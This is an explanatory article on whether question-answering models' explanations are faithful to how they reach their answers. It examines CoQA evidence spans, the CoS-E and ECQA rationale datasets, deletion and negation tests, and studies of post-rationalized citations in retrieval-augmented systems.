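# Whether question-answering models can explain their answers, and what explanation datasets such as CoQA and CoS-E show about their reasoning

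## Question-answering models and the kinds of explanation they can give

Question answering is a task in natural language processing, the study of computer programs that handle human language. A question-answering model takes in a question, sometimes with other text, and gives an answer. Some models also give a reason for the answer, and researchers have collected large sets of human reasons to train them. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviewed 65 datasets of textual explanations, most of them only a year or two old at the time. A model trained on such data can produce fluent reasons. Whether those reasons reflect how the model got its answer is a separate question, and much of the difficulty of the subject lies in not confusing it with easier questions that resemble it.

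### Questions with a passage and questions without one

In one common setting, the model answers questions about a text it is given. Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018), in *CoQA*, built a dataset of about 127,000 questions from 8,000 conversations about short passages. The model receives the passage and the conversation so far, and gives a short free-text answer, or "unknown" if the passage does not answer the question. In one passage, Jessica is turning 80 and expects her granddaughter Annie, her daughter Melanie and Melanie's husband Josh. The questioner asks whether she plans to have any visitors and then, after a yes, "How many?" The second question makes no sense without the first. The answer is "Three", which the passage does not state, so the model has to find the visitors and count them.

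The other setting has no passage. *COMMONSENSEQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) presents 12,247 multiple-choice questions about everyday life, each with five candidate answers. One question is where to stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet, and the choices are waterfall, bridge, valley, stream and bottom. A person picks "bridge" at once. The input has no information about how wet one gets on a bridge, so a model must have learned this in training.

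An earlier version of the same dataset had three answer choices per question. One of its questions will serve as an example throughout: "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?" The choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The gold answer, the one labeled correct in the dataset, is "have fun".

A multiple-choice model can answer a question without writing any text. In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) used BERT, a neural network that reads text and, in this use, outputs scores. They trained it to score the question paired with each candidate answer. A model of this kind produces only a choice and some numbers, so something else has to write any explanation in words.

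### How a language model produces text

A question-answering model is usually a language model. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability P(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁) to every token that could come next. To generate text, a program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and once "Charles" has been added, it gives "Darwin" a high probability too. Its training text contained many questions followed by answers, so an answer is a likely continuation of a question.

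A language model computes each new word from the text so far, including its own earlier words, so a reason written before an answer could affect that answer. The model produces the reason by next-token prediction, as it does the rest of its text. It may write "because friends enjoy each other's company" simply because people often write such things after similar questions. Next-token prediction does not by itself require the stated reason to match the computation that produced the answer.

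Developers adapt a language model to a task mainly by fine-tuning or prompting. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with their gold answers and human reasons. This changes the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) treats fine-tuning as the same procedure as the original training, with the same aim of making the actual next token more probable, but on a much smaller dataset of higher quality. Prompting leaves the parameters unchanged. The user puts the task into the input text, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model continues from there. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, tested a model of 175 billion parameters this way, without further training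 on the individual tasks. In practice, developers combine the two methods because a model still needs some tuning before it follows instructions accurately, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

Fine-tuning a model on human reasons adjusts its parameters to make the words of those reasons more probable. The model may become very good at producing them, but this training rewards it for resembling what people write, not for describing itself accurately. Its explanations are therefore not necessarily evidence of how it reached its answers.

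### Evidence spans, rationales and chains of facts

Explanations in these datasets come in three forms. One is the evidence span, a stretch of the input text that someone has marked as supporting the answer. For example, when the questioner asks how old Jessica would be, the answer is "80" and the span is "she was turning 80". The CoQA annotators marked such spans for their answers, but a model under test does not receive them and has to find its own evidence. A reader can check a span against the passage, but the span does not show the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the answer. For the answer "Three", the span consists of the sentences that name Annie, Melanie and Josh, and the reader has to count the names.

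A rationale is a reason that a person or a model writes in free text, and it may use knowledge that the input does not contain. Rajani and colleagues collected rationales for CommonsenseQA in a dataset called Common Sense Explanations, or CoS-E. For the hamburger question, a human contributor wrote, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." Marking words in the question could not have supplied "a good time". A rationale that a model writes for its own answer is called a self-explanation.

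Structured explanations constrain the writer more. The most common type is a chain of facts that lead to the answer step by step. In *Learning to Explain*, Jhamtani and Clark (2020) use the question of what can cause a forest fire. The answer is "static electricity", and the chain has two facts: static electricity can cause sparks, and sparks can start a forest fire. Their questions come from *QASC*, by Khot, Clark and colleagues (2019), who designed them so that the link between the facts is missing from the question. For example, one asks what the differential heating of air can be harnessed for. The answer is electricity production, and the missing link is wind. For *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) had trained annotators build trees, in which facts combine into intermediate conclusions and these combine into the answer. Each question took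 about 20 minutes.

Chains and trees look more like reasoning than a highlighted sentence does, but neither of these two projects examines how a question-answering model reaches its answer. Jhamtani and Clark start from a question and its correct answer, retrieve candidate pairs of facts from a corpus of 17 million sentences, and train a classifier to pick out the pairs that justify the answer. The tree-writing models of Dalvi and colleagues also receive the correct answer as part of their input. Jhamtani and Clark state that their aim is to give users a credible reason that an answer is correct.

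The names in this area are easy to confuse. CoQA is a conversational dataset with questions based on passages. CoS-E has a similar name but annotates CommonsenseQA, as does a later dataset, ECQA. The abbreviation "CQA" also has two meanings. The survey *Conversational Question Answering* (2021) uses it for conversational question answering, the field to which CoQA belongs, while Rajani and colleagues use it for CommonsenseQA.

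| Dataset | What the model receives | Answer | Human explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | Passage and conversation so far | Free text | Evidence span in the passage |
| CommonsenseQA | Question and choices | One of the choices | None |
| CoS-E | The CommonsenseQA questions | The CommonsenseQA answers | Rationale, plus highlighted words in the question |
| ECQA | The CommonsenseQA questions | The CommonsenseQA answers | Rationale |

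The term "rationale" is also problematic. Reddy and colleagues use it for their spans, but Wiegreffe and Marasović record the objection that this use implies human-like intent. Calling marked text an "evidence span" avoids the problem and allows "rationale" to be used for reasons in someone's own words.

### Explaining before the answer or after it

A rationale can come before or after the answer, and Rajani and colleagues tried both. They fine-tuned GPT, an early language model from OpenAI, on the CoS-E rationales. In the explain-then-answer version, GPT received the question and the choices, followed by the words "commonsense says", and wrote a rationale. BERT then read the question and the rationale and chose an answer. In the answer-then-explain version, GPT's input already contained an answer, followed by "because", and GPT wrote the rest. Today, a single model often does both steps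 of explain-then-answer by writing step-by-step text, known as a chain of thought, before its final answer.

Rajani and colleagues call their explain-then-answer version "reasoning" and their answer-then-explain version "rationalization", but the order alone doesn't justify these labels. When the rationale comes first, it is available when the model computes the answer, but the model may not use it. When the answer comes first, the rationale cannot have contributed to it but could still accurately describe what did, as people's after-the-fact explanations sometimes do. Readers can't infer the order from the wording either, because Rajani and colleagues found that the rationales from their two versions were often identical, or differed only in word order or in the choice they named.

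### Four claims about one sentence

Suppose a model answers the hamburger question with "have fun" and adds that friends who eat together have a good time. We could make four different claims about this explanation.

The explanation may support the answer. Whether it does depends on facts about people eating with friends, so we can assess it without examining the model. If friends who eat together generally have a good time, that is evidence for "have fun", though not proof. The question asks what people are *trying* to do, and a strict reader would want a further premise, that people meet their friends in order to enjoy themselves.

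The sentence may also convince a reader. Plausibility is how convincing a person finds an explanation as support for the answer. Readers can accept a bad argument or reject a good one, and they can disagree with each other. Jhamtani and Clark showed each of their fact chains to three crowdworkers and asked whether the two facts together justified the answer. Pairs of workers gave the same yes-or-no verdict 74% of the time, but agreed only 45% of the time when their answers were compared using finer categories. Support and plausibility are easy to confuse because researchers usually measure support by asking people. Jhamtani and Clark make human judgment part of their definition of support, counting a chain as valid if a person would reasonably draw the conclusion from it. Dalvi and colleagues try to separate the two by judging whether a derivation is correct separately from whether it is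 useful to show to someone.

A third possibility is that the sentence helps another model. Rajani and colleagues used this idea in their setup, where GPT writes the explanation and BERT answers the question. Comparing BERT's accuracy with and without the explanation tests whether it helps. A gain would show that the text helps BERT, but not why. The explanation may give away the answer, since "a good time" is very nearly a paraphrase of "have fun". This problem, where the answer can be guessed from the explanation alone, is called leakage. A bare hint might have improved BERT's accuracy just as much.

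Finally, the sentence may describe what the first model did. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what led the model to its answer. The question "What are people trying to do?" calls for a verb, and of the three choices, only "have fun" contains one; "tasty" is an adjective and "indigestion" a noun. A model could pick the right answer from grammar alone, without using the friends or the hamburger. Its remark about a good time would still support the answer, satisfy most readers, and probably help a second model, but it would be a false account of what the first model did. "It was the only choice with a verb in it" would be an exact account, but almost nobody would accept it as a reason why people eat hamburgers with friends.

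Models do take shortcuts of this sort, though nothing here shows that any particular model answers the hamburger question by grammar. Talmor and colleagues cite earlier work on the Story Cloze Test, a dataset in which a model must choose the right ending for a short story. Models in that work scored well by looking only at the proposed endings. A model that ignores the story can hardly be relying on the events in it, even if it gives a sensible-sounding rationale about them.

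The people who wrote the explanations in CoQA and CoS-E were justifying their own answer or one that the dataset already counted as correct, not explaining a model's choice. Wiegreffe and Marasović list three uses for such explanations: to give models extra training data, to teach models to explain their predictions, and to judge how plausible a model's explanation is by how closely it agrees with the human one. They don't list testing faithfulness as a use, and they note that researchers use human highlights to evaluate only plausibility.

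## Passage evidence: what CoQA's highlighted spans show

The people who answered CoQA's questions also highlighted its evidence spans. Reddy and colleagues showed each pair of crowdworkers a passage, and one worker asked questions about it while the other answered. The answerer first highlighted a stretch of the passage, which the interface copied into the answer box, and then edited the copy into a natural reply. Answerers changed 78% of these copies, counting changes as small as a capital letter or added punctuation. The conversations cover seven domains: children's stories, literature, school English exams, news, Wikipedia, Reddit and science. The researchers kept the Reddit and science passages for testing models on kinds of text they had not trained on.

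This procedure ties the answer closely to the span. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, two thirds of the answers appear word for word in the passage, and most of the others are "yes" or "no". The link between the question and the span is looser, partly because the interface prompted questioners to rephrase when they typed a word from the passage. In a sample of 150 questions, 30% shared a content word with the span, 43% paraphrased it, and 27% needed something that the span doesn't contain. For example, one question was whether a character was loud and boisterous, and the span describes him putting his feet down as softly as a cat, so the reader has to know that cats walk quietly.

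To answer "How many?" about Jessica's visitors, a reader has to do more than find the right sentences. The two sentences in the span name four people, including Jessica, and mention Melanie twice, so the reader has to leave out Jessica and count Melanie once to get "Three". The answerer marked the same two sentences for the next question, "Who?", whose answer is "Annie, Melanie and Josh". The span supports both answers but doesn't show how the reader gets from the sentences to either one.

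Models under test do not receive these spans, and Reddy and colleagues score only the answer. They use F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how much the answer's words overlap with those of human answers. A model that answers "Three" gets full credit whether it counted the visitors or guessed a common small number. On Reddy and colleagues' leaderboard, people score 88.8, and a combination of several models reached 90.7 in September 2019. That score is strong, but it does not show whether the models used the evidence that people marked.

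### A model that displays its evidence

One of the original 2018 systems did show which part of the passage it used. Reddy and colleagues combined two neural networks, DrQA and PGNet. DrQA takes the passage and the question and selects a span of the passage. PGNet, which can copy words from its input, then generates an answer from only the question and that span. For one counting question, DrQA selected "current affairs, politics, and culture" and PGNet generated "three".

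This pipeline scored 65.1 F1. The best model in the comparison, an extended DrQA, scored 65.4 but displayed no separate evidence. It could point to words in the passage or to "yes" and "no", which the researchers had added to the end of the passage. Showing the evidence therefore reduced accuracy very little. On counting questions whose answer is not in the passage, the pipeline scored 24.8, compared with 8.8 for the extended DrQA and 88.3 for people.

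That gain comes from PGNet's ability to write words that aren't in the passage, not from the displayed evidence. The extended DrQA can only point to text in the passage, so it cannot answer "three" when the passage lists three things without giving the number, while PGNet can. Counting questions make up less than 2% of the dataset, so a large gain on them hardly changes the overall score.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with evidence marked by people, treats pipelines of this type as faithful by construction, meaning that their evidence is a true account of how they got the answer. The second network, PGNet, receives only the selected text from the passage, so we know which part it had available. This guarantee is narrow, because PGNet also receives the question and could guess a "yes" from its wording. DrQA processes the whole passage and does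 not explain its choice of span.

Another problem is that Reddy and colleagues trained DrQA to point to the answer alone if it lay inside the human span. For "How old would she be?", the target was "80", not "she was turning 80". In such cases the pipeline's "evidence" just repeats the answer, and a reader has to go back to the passage to check it.

### Keeping only the span, and removing it

Most question-answering models read the whole passage at once, so nothing in their design guarantees that a span mattered. DeYoung and colleagues test this by changing the input. Let *x* be the full input, *r* the span, and *j* the answer that the model predicts from *x*. Write *m*(*x*)ⱼ for the probability that the model gives to *j*. The two measures are:

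comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*)ⱼ − *m*(*x* without *r*)ⱼ

sufficiency = *m*(*x*)ⱼ − *m*(*r* alone)ⱼ

Comprehensiveness measures how much the probability of the model's answer falls when the span is removed. A high score means that the model's confidence depended on the span. Sufficiency measures how much the probability falls when only the span remains. Confusingly, a low sufficiency score is better, because it means that the span alone supports nearly the same confidence.

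The numbers below are invented. Suppose two models both answer "Three" to the question about Jessica's visitors, and the question and the earlier conversation stay in the input throughout.

| Invented model | Full passage | Span removed | Span alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The two models look equally good on sufficiency but differ on comprehensiveness. Removing the visitors from the passage barely lowers model B's confidence in "Three." The model may have learned that "three" is a common answer to "How many?", or it may be using a hint elsewhere.

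Comprehensiveness can also be low even when a model relied on the removed text. In one CoQA passage, a girl named Sandy explains that her father has lost his job, and another character later repeats this. A model could rely on the first statement and still give the right answer after its removal, because the second remains. A fall in probability is ambiguous too, since deleting words can leave broken text that the model handles poorly. DeYoung and colleagues report scores for randomly chosen words as a baseline, and they call how to measure faithfulness an open question.

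Their results show that the words that best match human evidence can have little influence on the model. They compared ways of ranking words by importance on MultiRC, a dataset of questions about passages. One used attention weights, numbers inside a network that control how much each word contributes to the next stage of processing. Another was LIME, which alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in output. The attention ranking agreed better with the human evidence, scoring 0.244 against 0.208 for LIME. But its comprehensiveness, the drop in the model's confidence when the top-ranked words are removed, was only 0.036, compared with 0.029 for random words and 0.213 for LIME.

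### Deleting and rewriting CoQA's evidence

Chaturvedi, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering*, ran tests of this kind on CoQA. They used the human spans to test whether a model relies on the evidence a person would use. They tested small and large versions of BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and XLNet, all fine-tuned on CoQA, and also prompted two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT. BERT and RoBERTa had a second training task, tagging the words in the evidence span. These two should have done well if practice at marking evidence were enough to make a model depend on it.

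The property under test is what Chaturvedi and colleagues call semantic faithfulness: a model's answers should track the meaning of the text. Write *T* for the text, *Q* for the question, ψ for an answer and *M*ₜ for the model given that text. In the case they test, the requirement is

*T*, *Q* ⊨ ψ if and only if *M*ₜ, *Q* ⊨ ψ

The symbol ⊨ means on the left that the text supports the answer, and on the right that the model gives it. If an edit to the text removes the support, the model should stop giving that answer. The definition also requires the model to give the same answer to two questions that mean the same thing. It compares the model with the text and doesn't consider explanations, so a model that guessed and admitted it would fail this test even though its explanation was truthful.

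The paper's opening example is a story about Cotton, a kitten who lives in a barn. Asked "Did she live alone?", XLNet correctly answers "no". It still answers "no" after Chaturvedi and colleagues delete the evidence, the statement that Cotton wasn't alone in her home above the barn.

To repeat this across the dataset, the researchers first cut each story off after the sentence containing the evidence, so that later sentences could not repeat it. Then they deleted every sentence that the evidence touched. The right answer was now "unknown". For most questions, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet can only select an answer from words in the text, so in those cases the researchers put the gold answer back at the end if the deletion had removed it. In their example, a story saying that Alan works in an office and goes to a nearby park after work becomes "Alan works in an office. park."

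The second intervention, called negation, rewrites the evidence so that the answer to a yes-or-no question flips. The researchers did this by hand for 275 CoQA questions. Adding or removing "no" or "not" was enough for only about 25 of them. For the rest, they changed the events, for instance by having a park visitor torment a boy instead of consoling him.

The table gives the percentage of exact matches with the gold answer for deletion, and the percentage of correct answers for negation.

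| Model | Evidence present | Evidence deleted | Evidence deleted, after new training | Yes/no, original | Yes/no, rewritten | Yes/no, both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 67.1 | 48.2 | 5.4 | 78.2 | 58.9 | 41.5 |
| BERT-large | 72.1 | 57.8 | 5.1 | 84.7 | 65.1 | 52.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 71.1 | 51.1 | 5.3 | 81.8 | 61.8 | 47.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 77.3 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 94.2 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
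| XLNet-base | 74.2 | 48.0 | 6.4 | 85.1 | 64.7 | 52.0 |
| XLNet-large | 78.5 | 44.3 | 5.5 | 90.2 | 68.7 | 59.6 |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-002) | – | 46.4 | – | 88.0 | 61.1 | 53.5 |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-003) | – | 28.0 | – | 94.2 | 61.5 | 56.7 |

With the evidence deleted, the six fine-tuned models still gave the gold answer in about half of cases. The newer InstructGPT model did so less often, but exact matching may understate its rate because it doesn't count a right answer within a longer sentence. Its word-overlap score was 45.6. Rewriting the evidence lowered the fine-tuned models' scores by around 20 points and the InstructGPT models' scores by rather more.

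Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely on superficial cues, such as a color word near an object's name when the question asks for that object's color. That is plausible, but the deletion figures probably overstate the problem. Only about 1% of CoQA's training questions have the answer "unknown", so training rarely rewarded the models for giving it. If a model has to pick something from "Alan works in an office. park." to answer where Alan goes, the stray word "park" is a reasonable choice.

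The researchers' check supports this reading for RoBERTa. They replaced the bare fragment with an unrelated sentence, written by another language model, that contained the gold answer. RoBERTa-base then matched the gold answer 28.2% of the time, down from 51.1%, while BERT and XLNet fell by 2 to 12 points. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, RoBERTa-base had done slightly better with the evidence deleted and the answer appended (59.1%) than with the evidence in place (56.7%). With the unrelated sentences it fell to 15.7%, so the appended fragment had evidently been giving the answer away.

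Guessing is also a problem when the answer isn't put back. The weakest network in Reddy and colleagues' original comparison scored only 27.5 F1 on development questions overall, but 60.2 on those whose answer was "no", because it tended to produce common answers. XLNet's "no" about the kitten could be such a guess, or it could come from the rest of the story, which mentions the farmer's horses sleeping in the barn.

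If a model gives the same answer after the evidence is deleted, that doesn't prove it ignored the evidence when it was there, even if the answer isn't a guess. A person may rely on the sentence saying that Cotton has company, but still infer "no" from the horses if that sentence is missing. Deletion tests whether the evidence was necessary for the answer, and evidence can contribute to an answer without being necessary.

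The negation results, especially the last column, are harder to dismiss, because a model that ignores the story and gives the same answer to both versions can never get both right. RoBERTa-large got both right on 67.3% of the questions, so it clearly used the evidence often, but it kept its original answer in 73 of the 275 cases after the text had changed. Some of the new gold answers are debatable. In one story, a door that someone had apparently kicked in became an open door, so the killers may have been invited in. The new gold answer to whether there was a break-in is "no", though a careful reader might say that the text doesn't settle the question.

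To make models sensitive to deletion, Chaturvedi and colleagues trained them to give the gold answer for intact stories and "unknown" for stories with the deletion. The survival rate fell from about half to about 6% or less. Accuracy on complete stories stayed about the same, except that XLNet-large lost about three points. But part of the improvement seems to come from spotting the stray fragment. When the original gold answer appeared in an unrelated sentence, the retrained RoBERTa models wrongly gave it only about 6% of the time, but BERT-base did so 36.3% of the time.

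This training made no significant difference to negation. Chaturvedi and colleagues report that it also did not fix a third weakness, failing to track which property belongs to which object. They tested CoQA-trained models on sentences such as "The blue car was standing in front of a red house." BERT-large was right 95.2% of the time on questions like "Was the car red?" but only 77.3% of the time on ones like "Was there a red car?", which means the same thing here. InstructGPT did far better, but an extra space in the prompt sometimes reversed the older version's answer.

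### Citations in current systems

Those models date from 2022 or earlier. The closest thing to CoQA's spans today is the source citation. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents and adds the best passages to a language model's input, and the model writes an answer with markers pointing to them. Because the model selects the evidence itself, the citation is a kind of self-explanation that can be tested for faithfulness.

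*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also causally influenced the statement. Suppose a model knows from training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, states this, and then cites a retrieved document that agrees. The citation is correct and would satisfy a reader who checked it, but the answer came from the model's memory. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. Some systems write the whole answer before searching for supporting documents, so the documents they cite cannot have influenced it.

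They devised a test for systems that write citations along with the answer. They recorded the cited answers that Command R+, Cohere's 104-billion-parameter model, gave to real user questions. Then they copied a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", into a different document and ran the model again. If it now cited that document for the phrase, they counted this as post-rationalization. The model cited 12% of altered documents when these were random, 57% when they were relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when it had already cited them for something else.

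Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control that the first study lacked. They measured how often a model cites the altered passage with the planted words and subtracted how often it cites the same passage without them. In their own runs, the model cited passages it had already cited 100% of the time without the planted words and 79% to 90% of the time with them, so the high rate after planting is not evidence that the planted words attracted the citations.

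A real effect remained for relevant passages that the model had not cited for the claim, where the control figure is zero. When Khan and Bhuyan added four words to such a passage, the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct moved its citation there in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three datasets based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on one based on web text. For example, when asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article on Ledger was still available.

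They also tested three search agents trained from the same model using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was slightly worse on the web dataset. The study could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, and the agents had to work from fixed passages instead of searching as they had in training. Still, the result is unsurprising, because the reward did not depend on whether the model had used the source it cited.

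The planting test shows that adding matching words to a passage can lead the model to cite it. It doesn't establish that the model took "Heath Ledger" from memory, since the original citation of the Ledger article may have been faithful. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that once the words are in the cartoon summary, citing it could count as obeying the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check the cases by hand to see how often this applies.

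A more direct method is to change a fact in the sources and check whether the answer changes. *Cited but Unused* (2026) replaces every occurrence of a value in the retrieved passages and their titles with a false one. If the model reports the false value, it used the passages, and if it keeps the original, it relied on memory. The method discards unclear cases and those in which the question contains the value. It is close to the negation test on CoQA, with the added complication that a model that normally relies on its sources may fall back on memory because the edited value looks wrong. *ProvenAI* (2026) instead removes whole sources and scores their influence separately from the correctness of the answer and of the citations. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) looks inside the model for the components that influence citing.

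Researchers can also ask a model whether a passage affected its answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) checked the replies by comparing models' answers with and without the passage. On FaithEval, a multiple-choice test, a model not trained on such comparisons answered yes in 98% of the cases where the passage had affected its answer, but also in 65% of those where it had not. Models trained on them answered yes in 86% to 92% of the cases where the passage had an effect and 21% to 38% of those where it did not. But a model trained only on comparisons involving users' suggestions answered yes in 15% of the cases where the passage had an effect.

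## Written commonsense reasons: what CoS-E and ECQA contain

CoQA's annotators could highlight the sentences in the passage that supported an answer. CommonsenseQA has no passage, so explaining its answers requires knowledge missing from the question. To build CoS-E, Rajani and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a question, its choices and the gold answer, highlighted the words in the question that justified that answer, and then wrote a short reason based on them.

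CoS-E has two versions because CommonsenseQA does. Version 1.0 explains the three-choice questions, with 7,610 items for training models and 950 development items for checking them. Version 1.11 explains the five-choice questions, with 9,741 training items and 1,221 development items. Neither version has reasons for the test questions, so researchers who want human reasons at test time use the development items.

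Only one worker explained each item, and much of the quality control was automatic. The web page rejected a reason if the worker had highlighted nothing, written fewer than four words, or only copied part of the question or a choice. Afterwards, Rajani and colleagues deleted reasons that followed a template, such as one stating that the answer "is the only option that is obvious", and collected new ones. These checks catch empty reasons, but a false or irrelevant sentence can pass all of them. Wiegreffe and Marasović contrast this with e-SNLI, a dataset of explanations about whether one sentence follows from another. Its creators compared the explanations with a list of 56 templates, replaced the 11% that closely matched one, and graded 1,000 random explanations by hand.

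The better CoS-E reasons state a fact that connects the question to the answer. One question asks what made a drunk man hard to understand. The answer is "slurred speech", and the worker wrote, "People who are drunk have difficulty speaking." Other workers argued by elimination. One question asks what people could do that involves talking, with the choices "confession", "carnival" and "state park". The worker wrote that confession "is the only vocal action". Rajani and colleagues found many reasons that mention a wrong choice to rule it out, and took this as a sign that the questions are hard even for people. But elimination is also an easy way to defend an answer someone else supplied.

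In CoS-E v1.0, 58% of the reasons contain the gold answer, and 23% contain no word from any of the choices. Leaking the answer matters mainly in tests of whether a reason helps a model. It isn't a fault for a human reader, since a reason for standing on a bridge will naturally mention the bridge.

### What the audits of CoS-E found

Many nonsensical reasons passed the checks on workers' writing. In v1.11, Wiegreffe and Marasović found "rivers flow trough valleys" 529 times, "health complications" 134 times, and variants of "this word is the most relevant" 522 times. Together these make up about 11% of the 10,962 reasons. The sentence about rivers has four words, the minimum, and Wiegreffe and Marasović think a single worker probably supplied it every time. "Health complications" has two words, so some reasons below the minimum were evidently accepted. They also quote examples that Narang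 and colleagues published in 2020, including one where "health complications" is the reason for answering "printer" to a question about what you fill with ink to print.

Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, found the sentence about rivers in 119 of the 1,221 development items, or 9.7%, and thought it valid for only one of them. If the count of 529 covers the whole dataset, about 4% of the training items have the sentence, so it would be more than twice as common in the items that researchers use for testing.

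One member of the team then classified each of the 1,221 reasons in the development set by whether it adds background knowledge that helps answer the question and whether it leaks the answer.

| | Leaks the answer | Does not leak the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adds background knowledge | 82 (6.72%) | 59 (4.83%) |
| Adds none | 547 (44.80%) | 533 (43.65%) |

The bottom row makes up 88.45% of the set. One question asks where to find a cheap book, and the answer is "discount store". The reason given is "discount shop retail shop", which is typical of reasons that leak the answer and add nothing. For a question about why someone would like a large house, a worker wrote "This word is most relevant", which neither leaks the answer nor adds anything.

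One of the 59 reasons that add knowledge without leaking the answer is for a question about what would *not* be true of a basketball that had a hole in it but kept its general shape. The answer is "full of air", and the worker wrote, "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it." Someone who saw only this sentence and the choices might well pick "punctured", so the reason helps only a reader who also has the question.

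Whether a sentence adds knowledge is partly a matter of opinion, so three members of the team checked the classification by independently classifying 100 of the reasons. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.84 for leakage and 0.65 for background knowledge. These scores leave some doubt about borderline cases, but such cases could hardly account for 1,080 of the 1,221 reasons.

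### ECQA and its reasons against the wrong choices

Aggarwal and colleagues published ECQA in 2021 to improve on CoS-E. It has one explanation for each of the 10,962 questions in CoS-E v1.11. According to *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (2023), they collected a one-sentence explanation for each candidate answer and then summarized these sentences into a single text. The annotations therefore include both the finished explanation and statements for or against individual choices, which *FaithLM* (2024) calls positive and negative properties. ECQA explanations are meant to cover what matters about the right choice, reject every wrong one, and avoid repetition.

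The difference is clear in a question about what you wait alongside in a reception area. The choices are "motel", "chair", "hospital", "people" and "hotels". The CoS-E worker rearranged the question around the answer, "people": "People waiting alongside with when you're in a reception area". The ECQA explanation starts with the same point but adds, "You cant wait along with a motel, hotel, chair or a hospital", and that people wait together in such places. The English is no better, but the explanation gives some idea of why the other choices are wrong.

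Sun and colleagues compared the two datasets in several small studies with crowdworkers. In one, workers saw a question, its answer, and the CoS-E and ECQA reasons side by side, and marked which reason added background knowledge, or chose "both" or "neither." A later study compared each dataset's reasons with model-written ones on the same 120 questions. In a third, workers imagined explaining the answer to someone without the necessary background, such as a child, and chose between the human reason and a plain restatement of the question and answer.

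| Study by Sun and colleagues | Items | CoS-E | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds background knowledge, CoS-E and ECQA side by side | 120 | 30% | 86% |
| Adds background knowledge, next to a model's reasons | 120 | 46% | 63% |
| Preferred to a plain restatement | 100 | 3% | 73% |
| Adds background knowledge, the team's own classification | 1,221 | 12% | – |

ECQA does better in every comparison, so the ranking is fairly secure, but the percentages depend on the set-up. Workers judged that the same CoS-E reasons gave background knowledge 30% of the time when shown beside ECQA's longer texts, and 46% of the time when shown beside a model's attempt. ECQA's score fell by more than 20 points when it was no longer shown beside CoS-E. The percentages therefore partly measure how good a reason looks compared with the one beside it. The paper also reports ECQA's share inconsistently, as 88% in the abstract,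 93% in the introduction and 85.8% in the table for the side-by-side study.

CoS-E does worse in the restatement study. For a question about where to find clothes that aren't pants, the CoS-E reason was "dress shop can a human find clothes that aren't pants", and the researchers wrote the same thing in better English. Workers rejected both the reason and the restatement for 92% of the CoS-E questions and slightly preferred the restatement for the rest. For ECQA, they rejected both in 14% of cases and chose the restatement in 9%, so some of its explanations also tell people nothing useful.

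ECQA requires annotators to reject every wrong choice, which may lead to bad explanations because some wrong choices are reasonable. One question asks where adults use glue sticks. The gold answer is "office", and the other choices include "classroom" and "at school". The annotator rejected these because "Adults don't go to classroom and school", although teachers do. Another question asks what the kids had done before they failed to clean up, and the answer is "play with toys". The annotator rejected "disneyland" by claiming that "every kid seems to clean up completely after their visit", which is probably not how anyone reached the answer.

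Sun and colleagues found that every ECQA explanation discusses the right choice before the others. A model that receives the explanation as input can exploit this by learning to pick whichever choice comes up first. The researchers tested this by training T5, a Google language model, to answer from the question, the choices and the explanation. With explanations for all the training items, T5 answered 97.79% of the development questions correctly when the explanations were in their original order, and 76.33% when they shuffled the sentences within each explanation.

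The drop in score on shuffled explanations must come largely from what the first model had learned about their order, because T5 models trained on shuffled explanations scored 96.56% on shuffled ones. Shuffling removes this cue, but the explanations can still give away the answer. Workers in the side-by-side study found such leakage in 83.3% of the ECQA explanations and 43.3% of the CoS-E reasons. ECQA's higher rate is to be expected, since its explanations discuss every choice and reject all but one.

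### Why agreement with a human reason cannot show faithfulness

Suppose that someone wrote a perfect version of ECQA, in which every explanation was true, relevant and clear. It would still tell us nothing about how a particular model answers the questions. The argument has four premises:

1. Each annotator wrote a reason for the gold answer, which the dataset had already fixed.
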